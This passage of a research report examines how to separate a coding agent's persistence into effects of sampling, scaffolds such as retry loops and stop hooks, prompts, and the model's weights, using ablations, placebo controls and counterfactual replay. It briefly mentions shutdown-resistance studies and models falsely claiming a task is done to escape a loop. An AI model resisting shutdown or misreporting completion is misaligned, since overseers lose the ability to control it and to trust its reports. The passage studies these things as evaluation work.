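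The notebook comparison therefore supports attributing the written goal to the whole agent, but not to its weights. Commenters on Google DeepMind's post disagreed mainly about whether this is reassuring. One of the investigators argued that a model that takes its goal from the context window is a powerful and dangerous tool, whereas one whose goal transfers across contexts is a dangerous agent. If the goal is in the text, people can add limits there and tell the model that the limits come first. A critic replied that continuity hardly matters, because staying switched on helps with almost any task, and each new copy of a model could work this out from whatever goal it had just received. The critic added that nobody can list every harmful shortcut in a prompt. The commenters agreed that current models give instructions a lot of weight, but differed over for how long prompting will be enough.

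The trading studies and the shutdown tests both gave models their goals in a prompt. Arike and colleagues call this a limitation, and cite evidence that models sometimes try to protect their values when no prompt tells them to. Another commenter on the shutdown post suggested replacing the maths task with a drive created by fine-tuning, and one of the investigators expected resistance to be stronger in that case. The same idea would work in the trading simulation, where researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model to prefer low-emission stocks, give an ordinary copy the same preference as a written instruction, and run both for 15 quarters. If they then deleted the instruction and cleared the record, only the fine-tuned copy should keep buying low-emission stocks.

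## Repeated sampling and chance changes of means

Random sampling can change the means a model uses even when the text it reads stays the same, so the coding agent's switch to a mirror may not be a response to the failed download. To find out, a tester needs to know how often the agent would switch, and how often it would succeed, if failure had no effect on its choices.

### Sampling and temperature

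For each possible next token i, the network computes a score z_i. The sampling program turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is the temperature, which a developer or user sets. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, and a low one concentrates them on the highest-scoring tokens. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the top token and so produces the same output for the same input text.

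Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the coding agent contacts the package server 60% of the time, tries a mirror 30% of the time and searches the disk for a local copy 10% of the time. If each command were a single token, these figures would be 78%, 20% and 2% at a temperature of 0.5, and 47%, 33% and 19% at a temperature of 2. Real commands are many tokens long and temperature acts on each token, so the effect on whole commands is harder to predict.

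Raising a model's temperature can make its actions more varied but less successful. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two unnamed models by government AI institutes in Singapore, the UK and elsewhere. On a set of hacking puzzles, raising one model's temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 increased the number of distinct tool calls by about 142% and lowered its average score by about 39%. The other model was less sensitive to temperature, probably because its sampling settings excluded very unlikely tokens.

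### How often chance alone succeeds

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P(\text{success within } n)=1-(1-p)^n$$

A coding agent that starts from scratch ten times, with a 15% chance of finding a working fix each time, has about an 80% chance (1 − 0.85^10) of getting the program to build at least once, even though no attempt affects the next.

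The formula applies to one task at a time, and using an average p for many tasks gives answers that are too high. For example, if half the tasks have p = 0.3 and half are impossible, the average p is still 0.15, but ten attempts solve only 49% of the tasks. The table shows this error for four coding agents. The DeepSeek-Coder-V2 figures come from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), and the others come from *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026).

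| Agent | Solved in one attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 15.9% | 5 | 57.9% | 29.6% |
| USEagent | 33.2% | 5 | 86.7% | 49.5% |
| OpenHands | 26.8% | 5 | 79.0% | 44.1% |
| Verdent | 76.1% | 3 | 98.6% | 81.2% |

Yang attributes the Verdent gap to failed attempts that stay in the context window and mislead later ones. That may be part of the explanation, but the first three agents started each attempt afresh and had larger gaps, so differences in difficulty could explain Verdent's gap too. The Verdent figures come from its own developer.

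Brown and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating success for each task separately. If C_i of N recorded attempts at task i succeeded, the chance that k attempts picked from them include a success is

$$1-\binom{N-C_i}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

They then average this over the tasks. Such estimates need several attempts at each task, because one result is weak evidence about p when chance plays a large part. In the joint testing exercise, one model solved 45 of 79 puzzles on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did the same on 39.

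### How often chance alone switches

Suppose an agent draws its means independently on every attempt, with probability q_i for means i. Two attempts in a row both use means i with probability q_i², so the chance that they differ is

$$P(\text{switch})=1-\sum_i q_i^2$$

With the coding agent's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the chance that two independent attempts use different means is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or 54%. An agent that ignores failure would change its means from one attempt to the next more than half the time. In four attempts, it would use more than one means 86% of the time.

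The 54% is an average over all pairs of attempts. After a particular means m has failed, the chance of a switch without any response to failure is 1 − q_m, which is 40% for the server and 70% for the mirror. A tester can use these figures to check whether failure makes a difference:

- The agent should switch away from m more often than 1 − q_m.
- The extra switches should go to means that could work. If only the local copy can work, the agent should try it more than 10% of the time.

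The second condition matters because an error message might only make the agent's choices more random, as a higher temperature does. One switch after the server fails is weak evidence, since it would happen 40% of the time anyway. If a tester restarts the agent from that point 20 times and it switches in 16 of them, the probability of getting at least 16 switches by chance is about 1 in 3,000.

Sometimes the sensible response to a failure is to repeat the action, as when a busy server times out. A good test therefore includes both temporary and permanent failures, and checks whether the agent retries after temporary ones and switches to another method after permanent ones. A coding scheme that gives retries and alternative routes the same code, as the one in *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) does, cannot be used for this test.

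Meeting both conditions rules out chance but not habit. An agent that drops whatever failed and chooses among the remaining options in its usual proportions would always leave the server and would try the local copy 25% of the time. It could have learned this habit from records of programmers dealing with failed downloads.

### Best-of-n selection

Developers often exploit chance deliberately. In best-of-n selection, they make n attempts and keep the one that a checker scores highest. Brown and colleagues did this with up to 250 independent attempts per task on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems reported in software projects. Each attempt was a complete run in which the model read and edited files. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system using a single attempt solved 43% at the time. (Current models do far better on tasks of this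 kind.)

Repeated sampling depends heavily on the checker. For code, the project's own tests can identify a working answer among hundreds of failures. For a small Llama model on maths problems without an automatic checker, increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when the final answer was chosen by majority vote or by a model trained to score answers, the same increase raised the final score only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

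The model must still be able to produce the answer. The older Pythia models solved none of the problems in a programming contest set, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Success therefore shows that a model can sometimes find the right means, but the system's consistent pursuit of the goal can come entirely from the checker. If someone replaced the tests with a program that favoured the longest comments, the system would select a different one of the same 250 attempts and would appear to have the goal of writing documentation.

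Keeping only the successful attempts also makes the record look purposeful. Suppose the coding agent draws up to three commands per attempt with its usual probabilities, stops if one works, and can succeed only with the local copy. A single attempt succeeds 27% of the time, and ten attempts include at least one success 96% of the time. Among the successful attempts, 37% find the local copy on the first command, and the other 63% fail once or twice first. Every record in the second group ends with a switch from a failed means to one that works. A reader who saw only these records would see the agent reroute successfully every time, although after any given failure it had only a 10% chance of trying the local copy next.

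The discarded attempts may contain most of the activity. In one part of the joint testing exercise, failed runs averaged 133 messages and successful runs averaged 28. A tester who wants to judge persistence therefore needs to see every attempt, or at least to know how many there were and how the developers chose the one they published.

### What a recorded failure does to small models

Independent draws are only a baseline, because a scaffold usually leaves the failed action and its error message in the context window. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured what this record does to the next action in six small models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. For a failed action a, the error message o and the earlier context C, he computed

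$$G=\log\pi(a\mid C)-\log\pi(a\mid C\oplus(a,o))$$

Here π is the model's probability of writing an action, and ⊕ means adding something to the context. A positive G means the record of the failure made the model less likely to repeat the action, as intended.

G was negative for all six models. In a simulated office with twelve tools, Gumaan made each failed call by adding a typical error to a correct one, such as a missing argument. He then compared the model's probabilities for four possible next calls. The failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. With greedy decoding, the models produced the exact failed call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. Three SmolLM2 models produced nearly all of these exact repeats, but the failed call's share rose in every model.

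One possible reason is that small models can't understand error messages. To test this, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one that only acknowledged the call. About 83% of the effect remained, so most of it came from the call's text being in the context window, where the model could copy it. Compared with the neutral message, the real error message made repetition slightly more likely in office tasks and slightly less likely when the models repaired programs. Failure therefore had little effect on what these models did next. Instructing them not to repeat failed calls made no measurable difference to the probability of repetition.

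Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed most of the effect. This is consistent with the copycat behaviour of cloned driving policies, so small agents may switch means less often than they would if their draws were independent.

Gumaan also let one model with about 500 million parameters act freely on 24 tasks, with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task. About 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier one. When the scaffold deleted each failed step from the record, the share rose to 80%, because greedy decoding gives the same action whenever the context is the same. (With random sampling, the deletion would produce something close to independent attempts.) When the decoder blocked exact repeats, the share fell to 8%, but the model solved no more tasks.

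In one of these runs, the model couldn't exactly repeat a call that had failed to write a file, so it made the call four more times with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. A tester who counted distinct actions would have recorded four reroutes.

Within each family, the effect was weaker in larger models. A line fitted to the results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but Gumaan argues against using this figure because it changes a lot when any one model is left out. He didn't test models with more than 1.7 billion parameters.

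### How larger models respond

Larger models also repeat themselves. On the hacking puzzles, Seah and colleagues counted runs in which a model made the same tool call, with the same arguments, at least three times in a row. This happened in 12.4% of runs for one model and 28.9% for the other.

These counts are hard to interpret without a baseline. If an agent chose among three commands with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, three independent draws would all match 24% of the time, although real agents have many more commands and would match by chance less often. Some repetition may also be useful. Entering "HEAD NORTH" three times, as the agent in the report's example did, might be a reasonable way to move through a text game.

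*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tests a situation where repeating the action is correct. Its tools have meaningless names, so agents have to discover what each one does, and 15% of valid calls time out at random. The table shows how often some of the models repeated a call after a timeout, and how many of 20 five-task episodes they completed.

| Model | Retried immediately | Retried at some point | Episodes completed |
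|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.8% | 78.7% | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 58.6% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.9% | 59.4% | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.1% | 32.8% | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9% | 18.7% | 17 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0 |

Toh and colleagues conclude that the strongest models recognise a timeout as noise, while weaker ones abandon correct ideas too soon. Claude Sonnet 5's results fit this conclusion well, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rarely retried and still completed 17 episodes. Interpreting a retry rate also requires knowing how often the model would repeat a call that had just worked.

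In another condition, the researchers reassigned a quarter of the tool names between tasks, so the right response when an old name failed was to stop using it. An agent often has to call a changed name at least once to discover the change. But Claude Sonnet 5, which was best at retrying, was slower to give up than Gemini 3.5 Flash, averaging 2.3 calls per task to changed names compared with 0.9.

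The number of extra actions gives a rough check on whether a model remembers its failures as it searches. If one of 27 other names is right, an agent that guesses at random and forgets its failures needs 27 tries on average, while one that rules out each wrong name needs 14. Gemini 3.1 Pro took about 152 actions to complete five tasks when the names changed and 81 when they didn't, or about 18 extra for each of the four changes. About one needed tool moved each time, so this looks more like ruling out names than forgetting them, though some of the extra actions may have had other purposes. The old and new names formed a ring that could be followed to the missing tool in six extra calls, but the agents generally searched name by name.

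Responses to permanent failure are clearer in tests where the model would rarely use the alternative if nothing had gone wrong. *OrchestraBench* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of arithmetic steps and introduced a tool failure through the prompt. The model did the calculation by hand and recovered in all 30 runs. When the task had a business setting, it recovered in 70% of runs. It never recovered when the fault was misleading information in its context, and retrying only reproduced the error. Both unnamed models in the joint testing exercise found other routes when testers removed a tool, for example by running system commands from inside Python. They sometimes still called the missing tool, probably because the prompt listed it.

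An older test, *Hell or High Water* (2025), found much less flexibility. Agents answered 830 questions using a library of 4,450 functions, and they struggled to find backup plans when functions were made unavailable.

Even in recent models, the decision to retry can depend on details that have nothing to do with the failure. In Liu, Liu and Lu's *RetryBench* (2026), a call to a software tool times out, and the model must decide whether to repeat it. The original request carries a key that lets the server recognise a repeat, so retrying with that key is safe. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the safe key in all 40 trials. When the prompt also listed an invalid key and called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the safe key in only 10 of 40. When the prompt called the same invalid key an "Alternative key string", Luna used the safe key in 39. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra,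 chose the safe key every time.

In 11 of the 30 trials where Luna went wrong, it retried with the invalid key, which could make the server do the job twice. The label seems to have prompted this change, and the new means was worse than the old one. The retry is technically a reroute, since the model changed its means after a failure, but it fails the requirement that extra switches go to means that could work.

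Liu and colleagues also tested whether the order of the options affects retries. They gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra no key and little information about whether the first call had gone through. Both models chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list. The difference came mainly from two of the four tasks, and the researchers don't explain it. Because of this effect, a tester has to take the baseline probabilities from the same prompt as the test, with the same options in the same order.

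## Swapping and removing parts of the scaffold

A model can try a different command only if the scaffold runs it again. A tester can measure how much of an agent's persistence comes from the scaffold by changing the scaffold and keeping the model the same. Retry loops are a good place to start, because developers build them to keep an agent going after the model has stopped.

### How a retry loop works

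Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* is a plugin for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with nearly 200,000 listed installs. The developer supplies a prompt, a maximum number of iterations and a "completion promise", which is a phrase such as "DONE" that the model should write when it has finished the task. Each iteration then runs as follows:

1. The model works on the prompt, running commands and editing files, until it ends its turn.
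2. Claude Code runs a stop hook, a script that it starts whenever the model tries to finish.
3. The script checks whether the loop has reached its limit and whether the model has written the promised phrase. In either case, it lets the session end.
4. Otherwise, it adds one to a counter, blocks the exit and returns the original prompt, which it reads from a file.
5. The model receives the prompt again, with its changed files and the project's version history still in place.

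The Chinese-language blog post *深入解析 Claude Code 的 Ralph Loop Stop Hook* quotes the script, which also returns a reminder of the phrase that will end the loop. The script checks for this phrase by comparing strings and never tests the program. *Ralph Wiggum Plugin*, a copy of the plugin's instructions, warns that the string comparison prevents developers from giving the model separate phrases for success and for being blocked, and recommends the iteration limit as the main safeguard. *ralph loop*, a version for the code editor Cursor, forbids the model to write the phrase falsely to escape the loop.

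*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) describes a simpler form, in which a shell command repeatedly restarts the model with the same prompt and an empty context window, so only the files carry information about earlier failures. The plugin keeps the model in a single session by blocking its exit, so failed attempts also stay in the context window, and the model may copy them, as Gumaan's small models did.

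### The blocked package server in a loop

Suppose the coding agent from the running example works inside this plugin, with a limit of ten iterations. In the first iteration, the model tries the package server, gets an error, reports that the network is down and ends its turn. The script finds no "DONE" and sends the prompt again. In the second, the model tries a mirror, reports another failure and stops. In the third, it finds the local copy, builds the program and writes "DONE". The commands are the same as in the original example, but here the model tried to stop after each failure.

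| Job | What does it in this agent |
|---|---|
| Holding the end | The prompt file, which the script copies back into the context window at each iteration |
| Choosing the means | The model, which picks the server, the mirror and the local copy |
| Detecting a failed download | The package tool, which prints an error for the model to read |
| Detecting an unfinished task | The script, which looks only for the phrase "DONE" |
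| Starting another attempt | The script |

The whole agent still has the goal of building the program, but crediting the model with the persistence would be a false positive, because without the loop the model would have stopped at the first error. The model does try a different method each time, but even that may be due to chance.

The loop can also make an honest model look more determined than a dishonest one. If the machine has no local copy, the build is impossible. An honest model never writes "DONE", so the loop restarts it until the limit, while a model that falsely writes "DONE" stops after one iteration. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* recommends that loops name several end states: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled and out of budget. A "blocked" state would let the model end the loop truthfully, and a tester could count how often the model used it.

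Changing one part at a time gives clearer evidence than reading the log:

- If the model reroutes with the stop hook switched off, the loop didn't cause the reroute.
- If the agent abandons the build when a tester puts another task in the prompt file after the first iteration, it was taking its goal from the file.
- If a fixed script that tries the server, the mirror and the disk in order succeeds as often as the model, the task is a poor test of how the model chooses its means.

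*Loop Engineering* (2026) reports a classification in which some loops run on a schedule, so a tester looking for what causes restarts has to check for timers outside the agent as well as stop hooks.

*AgentBrew* (2026) uses a strong model to teach a weaker one, and tests the effect of removing a loop that lets the weaker model retry failed maths problems with provisional notes. The weaker model's success rate in training was 92.2% on one problem set and 91.3% on another with the loop, compared with 89.6% and 87.6% without it. The loop cut failures by roughly a quarter to a third. But removing it takes away both the extra attempts and the notes, and the weaker model might have solved some of those problems on a second attempt without notes.

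*LoopsBench* (2026) compares four loops on long coding tasks. Anthropic's dynamic workflows, which launch specialised workers with their own context windows, solved 24.11% of the tasks, and a Ralph loop solved 7.84%. The workflows used about 98 context windows or compacted segments per run, compared with 13 for the Ralph loop. These systems differ in much more than how they restart, so the gap in solve rates doesn't measure how much retrying helps.

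### The same model in different scaffolds

A June 2026 survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, collects scores for the same models in different scaffolds. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems for an agent to fix, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks. The survey's table leaves out SWE-bench Verified scores that model companies reported with their own closed scaffolds.

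| Benchmark | Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 |
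| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 0.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5 | 33.9% | 49.6% | 15.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% | 78.4% | 13.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 76.4% | 18.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% | 80.2% | 20.8 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between scaffolds is narrower for stronger models. The survey's 4.4-point gap for Opus combines results from two models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. The scores come from different sources with different settings, which can matter more than the scaffold. In a minimal scaffold, Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with extended thinking and 74.4% with medium reasoning, a difference three times as large as the 0.8 points between its two scaffolds. The gap also tends to grow with the number of scaffolds tried, and the table covers six for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only two for Opus 4.5.

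Comparing the same two scaffolds each time avoids the second problem. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with public SWE-bench Verified scores. One scaffold with extra tools beat the minimal mini-SWE-agent by 10.4 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.5 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 5.6 with Claude Opus 4. Much of this narrowing comes from stronger models leaving fewer failures to fix, since the extra tools removed 22%, 21% and 17% of the failures under mini-SWE-agent. For another scaffold, OpenHands, the share of failures removed fell from 29% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 16% with Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that stronger models did need it less.

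Terminal-Bench shows no such narrowing. Among the 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, the median gap was 13.6 points. GPT-5.3-Codex also ran out of time in 20.7% of trials in one scaffold and 8.1% in another. These are public submissions with different prompts and budgets, so Guo and colleagues treat them as observational evidence.

In their own experiments, published in September 2026, Hu and colleagues tested ten Qwen and DeepSeek models on three benchmarks, pairing each model with mini-SWE-agent and with OpenCode, a much more elaborate scaffold. On 300 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 percentage points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 (about eight problems) with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode barely helped the weakest, helped those in the middle more, and made almost no difference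 to the strongest (34.3% against 33.7%).

On two more open-ended benchmarks, the pattern reversed, and only the stronger models benefited consistently from OpenCode. Hu and colleagues suggest that software repair follows a fairly fixed workflow and that developers may have trained recent models on such tasks. If so, training can provide some of what a scaffold provides to a weaker model, and an agent's success after a tester removes parts of the scaffold may show only that the model learned in training to do what those parts did.

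### Adding components one at a time

Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent, separately and then all together, to find out which parts of a scaffold matter. They tested each version on all 200 tasks in ProgramBench, where an agent has to write a whole program that behaves like a reference program. The table shows some of the changes relative to mini-SWE-agent.

| Added component | Qwen3.7-Max: score | Qwen3.7-Max: steps | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: score | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: steps |
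|---|---|---|---|---|
| File tools | +4.57 points | +2% | +3.54 points | +15% |
| Specialised helper agents | +5.91 points | +36% | +4.46 points | +34% |
| Context compression | −4.86 points | −41% | −3.85 points | −62% |
| All components | +7.37 points | +28% | +6.21 points | +43% |

Context compression, a form of compaction, made these agents stop much sooner. In the *T1* training campaign, lost summaries made agents run longer because they repeated finished work. A tester who measured persistence by number of steps could therefore draw opposite conclusions from two faults of the same kind.

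More activity doesn't explain the gains either. General-purpose helper agents raised the number of tool calls by 51% for Qwen and 83% for DeepSeek, but lowered both models' scores. On one task, mini-SWE-agent ran the reference program 133 times and passed 25% of the tests, while the agent with the full set of components ran it 43 times and passed 68%. On another, mini-SWE-agent ran it 3 times and passed 62%, while the agent with the full set ran it 45 times and passed 75%. Mini-SWE-agent looks like the more persistent of the two on the first task and the less persistent on the second, but it explored badly on both.

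With either model, the gains from the tools and the specialised helpers add up to more than the gain from the full scaffold. Removing a component from the full scaffold may therefore give a different estimate of its effect than adding it to an empty one.

Some components produce reroutes directly. *Three Roles, One Model* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) uses one small Qwen model to act as the agent, summarise the record and correct the agent's code. The corrector sees the error and the code but not the conversation, which stops the agent from repeating the same failure. The scaffold raised success on 168 everyday app tasks from 5.4% to 8.9%, which is only about six more tasks, and the summariser may account for some of them. But all three roles use the same weights, so any reroute that starts with the corrector depends on the scaffold withholding the conversation from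 it.

A scaffold can force a switch even more simply by removing a tool from the model's list after it fails. If the scaffold removed the package server, the coding agent would have to try something else or stop, even if it had never read the error message.

### Prompts that demand persistence

The text in a scaffold can also make an agent persist. *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents working but slow programs and similar starting points, and 2 to 12 hours to improve them. An agent's persistence in testing and revising predicted its final score better than the quality of its first attempt did. In a two-hour task to speed up a calculation, Claude Opus 4.6 made 44 rounds of improvements and cut the running time from about 750 milliseconds to 18, while Grok 4.20 ran the test script once and soon stopped.

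All the models in this comparison used the same scaffold, so it is better evidence about the models than a comparison of whole products. But it doesn't show that persistence is a fixed property of the weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall with a median of only 12 steps, compared with 57 for Claude Opus 4.6, so a short run isn't always a sign of giving up.

Xu and colleagues then tried four models in other scaffolds on 25 of the tasks. In mini-SWE-agent, which its developers designed for editing code and submitting a fix, the models tended to submit too early. The researchers added a system prompt that included the instruction "DO NOT submit at first pass". It also instructed the model to keep going until it had used a meaningful part of its budget or matched a reference solution, and it included a rule for rerouting, which was to "revert and try something else" if a change made the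 result worse.

Kimi K2.6 scored 0.64 out of 1 with this prompt, compared with 0.21 in a lightweight scaffold called pi-mono, and the average cost per attempt rose from $0.40 to $2.05. Two smaller models gained 0.13 and 0.20 over their scores in the benchmark's usual scaffold, but GPT-5.4 lost 0.03. GPT-5.4 had the highest score of the four in pi-mono, at 0.50. This comparison doesn't isolate the prompt's effect, because the three scaffolds also differ in other ways.

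When an agent with a prompt telling it to persist abandons a failed change and tries another, it is following a written rule. A model that stops early without the prompt doesn't necessarily lack persistence, since a scaffold designed for quick fixes may lead it to treat the first working version as the end of the task. A tester could learn more by comparing three versions of the same scaffold: one with the persistence prompt, one with no extra prompt, and one with a prompt of similar length that gives advice about performance but doesn't mention persisting.

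### Placebo controls

The third version is a placebo control. In a drug trial, some patients take a pill without the drug so that researchers can separate the drug's effect from the effect of taking a pill. Removing part of a scaffold also changes several things at once. Removing a written plan, for example, shortens the context and moves the remaining text. Even irrelevant text can affect an agent, as Arike and colleagues found when they filled a trading agent's record with meaningless sentences. An ablation that compares an agent with and without the plan can't separate these effects from the effect of the plan's content.

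Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, built a placebo for plans. They used retail customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, where an agent has to change orders or arrange refunds according to a policy. Agents worked in one of three main conditions:

- **Plan:** a prewritten plan for the task.
- **Shuffled text:** random words from the shop's policy, with the same word count and the same wrapper as the plan.
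- **Minimal:** no added text.

For each matched cell c, meaning the same model, task and repetition number, Y is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. The estimated effect of the plan's content is the average difference over the set C of all matched cells:

$$\hat{\tau}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\left(Y_{c,\text{plan}}-Y_{c,\text{shuffled}}\right)$$

Across 265 cells, the plans raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points, a net gain of 19 successes. The 90% interval is 1.15 to 13.36 points, which the researchers calculated by repeatedly resampling the 23 tasks because runs on the same task aren't independent. The gain was about 13 points on the more complex tasks and 2 on the simpler ones.

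Shuffled text might harm an agent, which would make the plan look better than it is. Agents with shuffled text did 1.89 points better than agents with no added text, but the interval runs from −3.45 to 7.09, so a small harm is possible. The shuffled text also matches the plan only in word count and packaging. A coherent plan for a different task would be a better control for the effect of having something readable to follow.

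The result depends on a few models. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen Turbo each gained about 13 points, while Kimi lost 1.5, and dropping either DeepSeek or Qwen widens the interval to include zero. The researchers also don't know exactly what information the plan writer had. If the writer had seen the correct sequence of actions, part of the gain would come from leaked answers.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a component that detects failure. After each run, the same model read the last few messages and judged whether the task was complete. Before this check, 57% of runs had looked finished but ended with the wrong result. The checker rejected 61% of the wrong results and 17% of the right ones. Ralph Loop instead relies on the model's own claim to have finished. At these rates, replacing that claim with a checker would send many more wrong results back for another attempt, along with some correct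 ones. The agent would then look more persistent without any change to its weights.

Another control separates the effect of advice from the effect of software. In *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol learned principles for supporting weaker models, then used them to build a new scaffold for each task. Three weaker models averaged 51.4% in the basic scaffold, 65.3% in Sol's scaffolds, and only 53.3% when given the same principles as plain text. Most of the gain therefore came from turning the advice into tools, checks and instructions. But Sol saw each task before building its scaffold, so it may have done some of the problem-solving that would otherwise be credited to the weaker model.

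The same approach works for retry loops. A tester could compare the full loop with one that replaces the retry prompt with unrelated text of the same length, and with fresh attempts that use the same total number of tokens. If the unrelated text works as well as the original prompt, the repeated instruction doesn't explain the loop's success, and the agent may only need another turn. If the fresh attempts work as well, chance and a bigger token budget are enough to explain it.

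### What success rates leave out

Most of these studies measure how often agents succeed, and a scaffold can raise success without changing how agents respond to obstacles. A better file-editing tool, for example, might make the first route work more often, so the agent has fewer failures to get around. To study rerouting, a tester has to block a route in every run and record what the model does next, how often it tries to stop, and which part of the scaffold restarts it.

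The model may also have adapted to a particular scaffold during training. Guo and colleagues describe a trend towards training models in interactive environments, so that planning and recovery are learned in the weights. A model that learned to recover from errors in one company's scaffold may fail in another because the tools have different names or the error messages look different. In the *AUTOLAB* comparison, the ranking of the four models changed with the scaffold, so a failure after a swap can come from a poor match between model and scaffold as easily as from a lack of persistence.

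Removing a part can have a similar effect. If a tester deletes all error messages, the model may produce strange commands because it has rarely seen a tool return nothing. That would not show that its goal had been in the error messages. Replacing them with a neutral message such as "command finished" disrupts the model's behavior less, but it also hides the failure.

It helps to test the same change on tasks without an obstacle. Suppose that removing the stop hook lowers the coding agent's success rate from 95% to 90% when the package server works, and from 70% to 30% when a firewall blocks it. The hook then matters far more for getting round the blockage than for ordinary builds. If both rates had fallen by 40 points, the change would have damaged the agent in general, but this would have looked like a loss of persistence to anyone who tested only the blocked case.

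## Replaying runs to divide persistence among model, scaffold and data

When a tester switches off the stop hook and reruns the coding agent from the start, the model also samples its commands again and may never reach the blocked server. Counterfactual replay avoids this problem by restarting a recorded run at a chosen step with one thing changed and comparing the outcomes. Researchers developed it mainly to find out why agents fail, but a tester can also use it to study why they keep going.

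### Naming a cause from the transcript

Reading a run's record to find the step that mattered takes less work than replaying the run, but it works badly. Who&When is a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems (groups of language-model agents that work together), in which experts marked the agent and the step responsible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports best automated results of 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, with some methods below random guessing. Newer systems do better, and *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) lists best published step scores of 28% and 52% on the benchmark's two parts.

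High scores can also come from a shortcut. Naagarajan and Streif studied failed runs from τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers. On three sets of these runs, always picking the last step as the cause was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. In most of the runs, the agent gave up while the goal was still within reach. No single step had put the goal out of reach, so by convention the label went on the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end. Replaying runs confirmed a step that put the goal out of reach in only 66 of 596 failures, and on failures of that kind, picking the last step did about as well as chance.

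The 67% to 96% range applies only to those three sets, although *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites it as a finding about existing benchmarks in general. The best rule of this type scored 12% and 16% on the two parts of Who&When.

When a model abandons a build, the last step in the log looks much the same whether the model knew no other way to get the packages, the scaffold had no retry loop, or a summary had dropped the instruction. Anyone who tries to explain from a log why a model rerouted instead of giving up faces the same problem.

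### How a replay works

1. Record everything the model received and produced, every tool result, and the state of the files and other programs.
2. Restore the run to the moment before a chosen step, and check the restored state against the record.
3. Change one thing, such as an error message.
4. Let the agent continue on its own many times, since random sampling makes the continuations differ.
5. Do the same with nothing changed, and compare the two sets of outcomes.

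There are several ways to restore a run. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, restart the agent's software, check that each request matches the record, and feed it the recorded results in place of live ones. Canale and Soulis re-execute every recorded action in a simulated back office for an online shop and check that every result is byte-for-byte identical.

Canale and Soulis score a replacement action a′ at step t by

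$$\hat\rho(t,a')=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}Y_j(t,a')-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}Y_j(t,a_t)$$

Y_j is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails, a_t is the agent's original action, and k is 5. The second term is a placebo control, like the shuffled text in the plan experiments. It is important because replaying the agents' own actions at random steps of 62 failed runs led to success in 27.7% of the continuations, with nothing corrected. Comparing against the placebo can also show that a proposed correction does harm. In one run a diagnosing model proposed a different refund, and none of the five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five after the original action.

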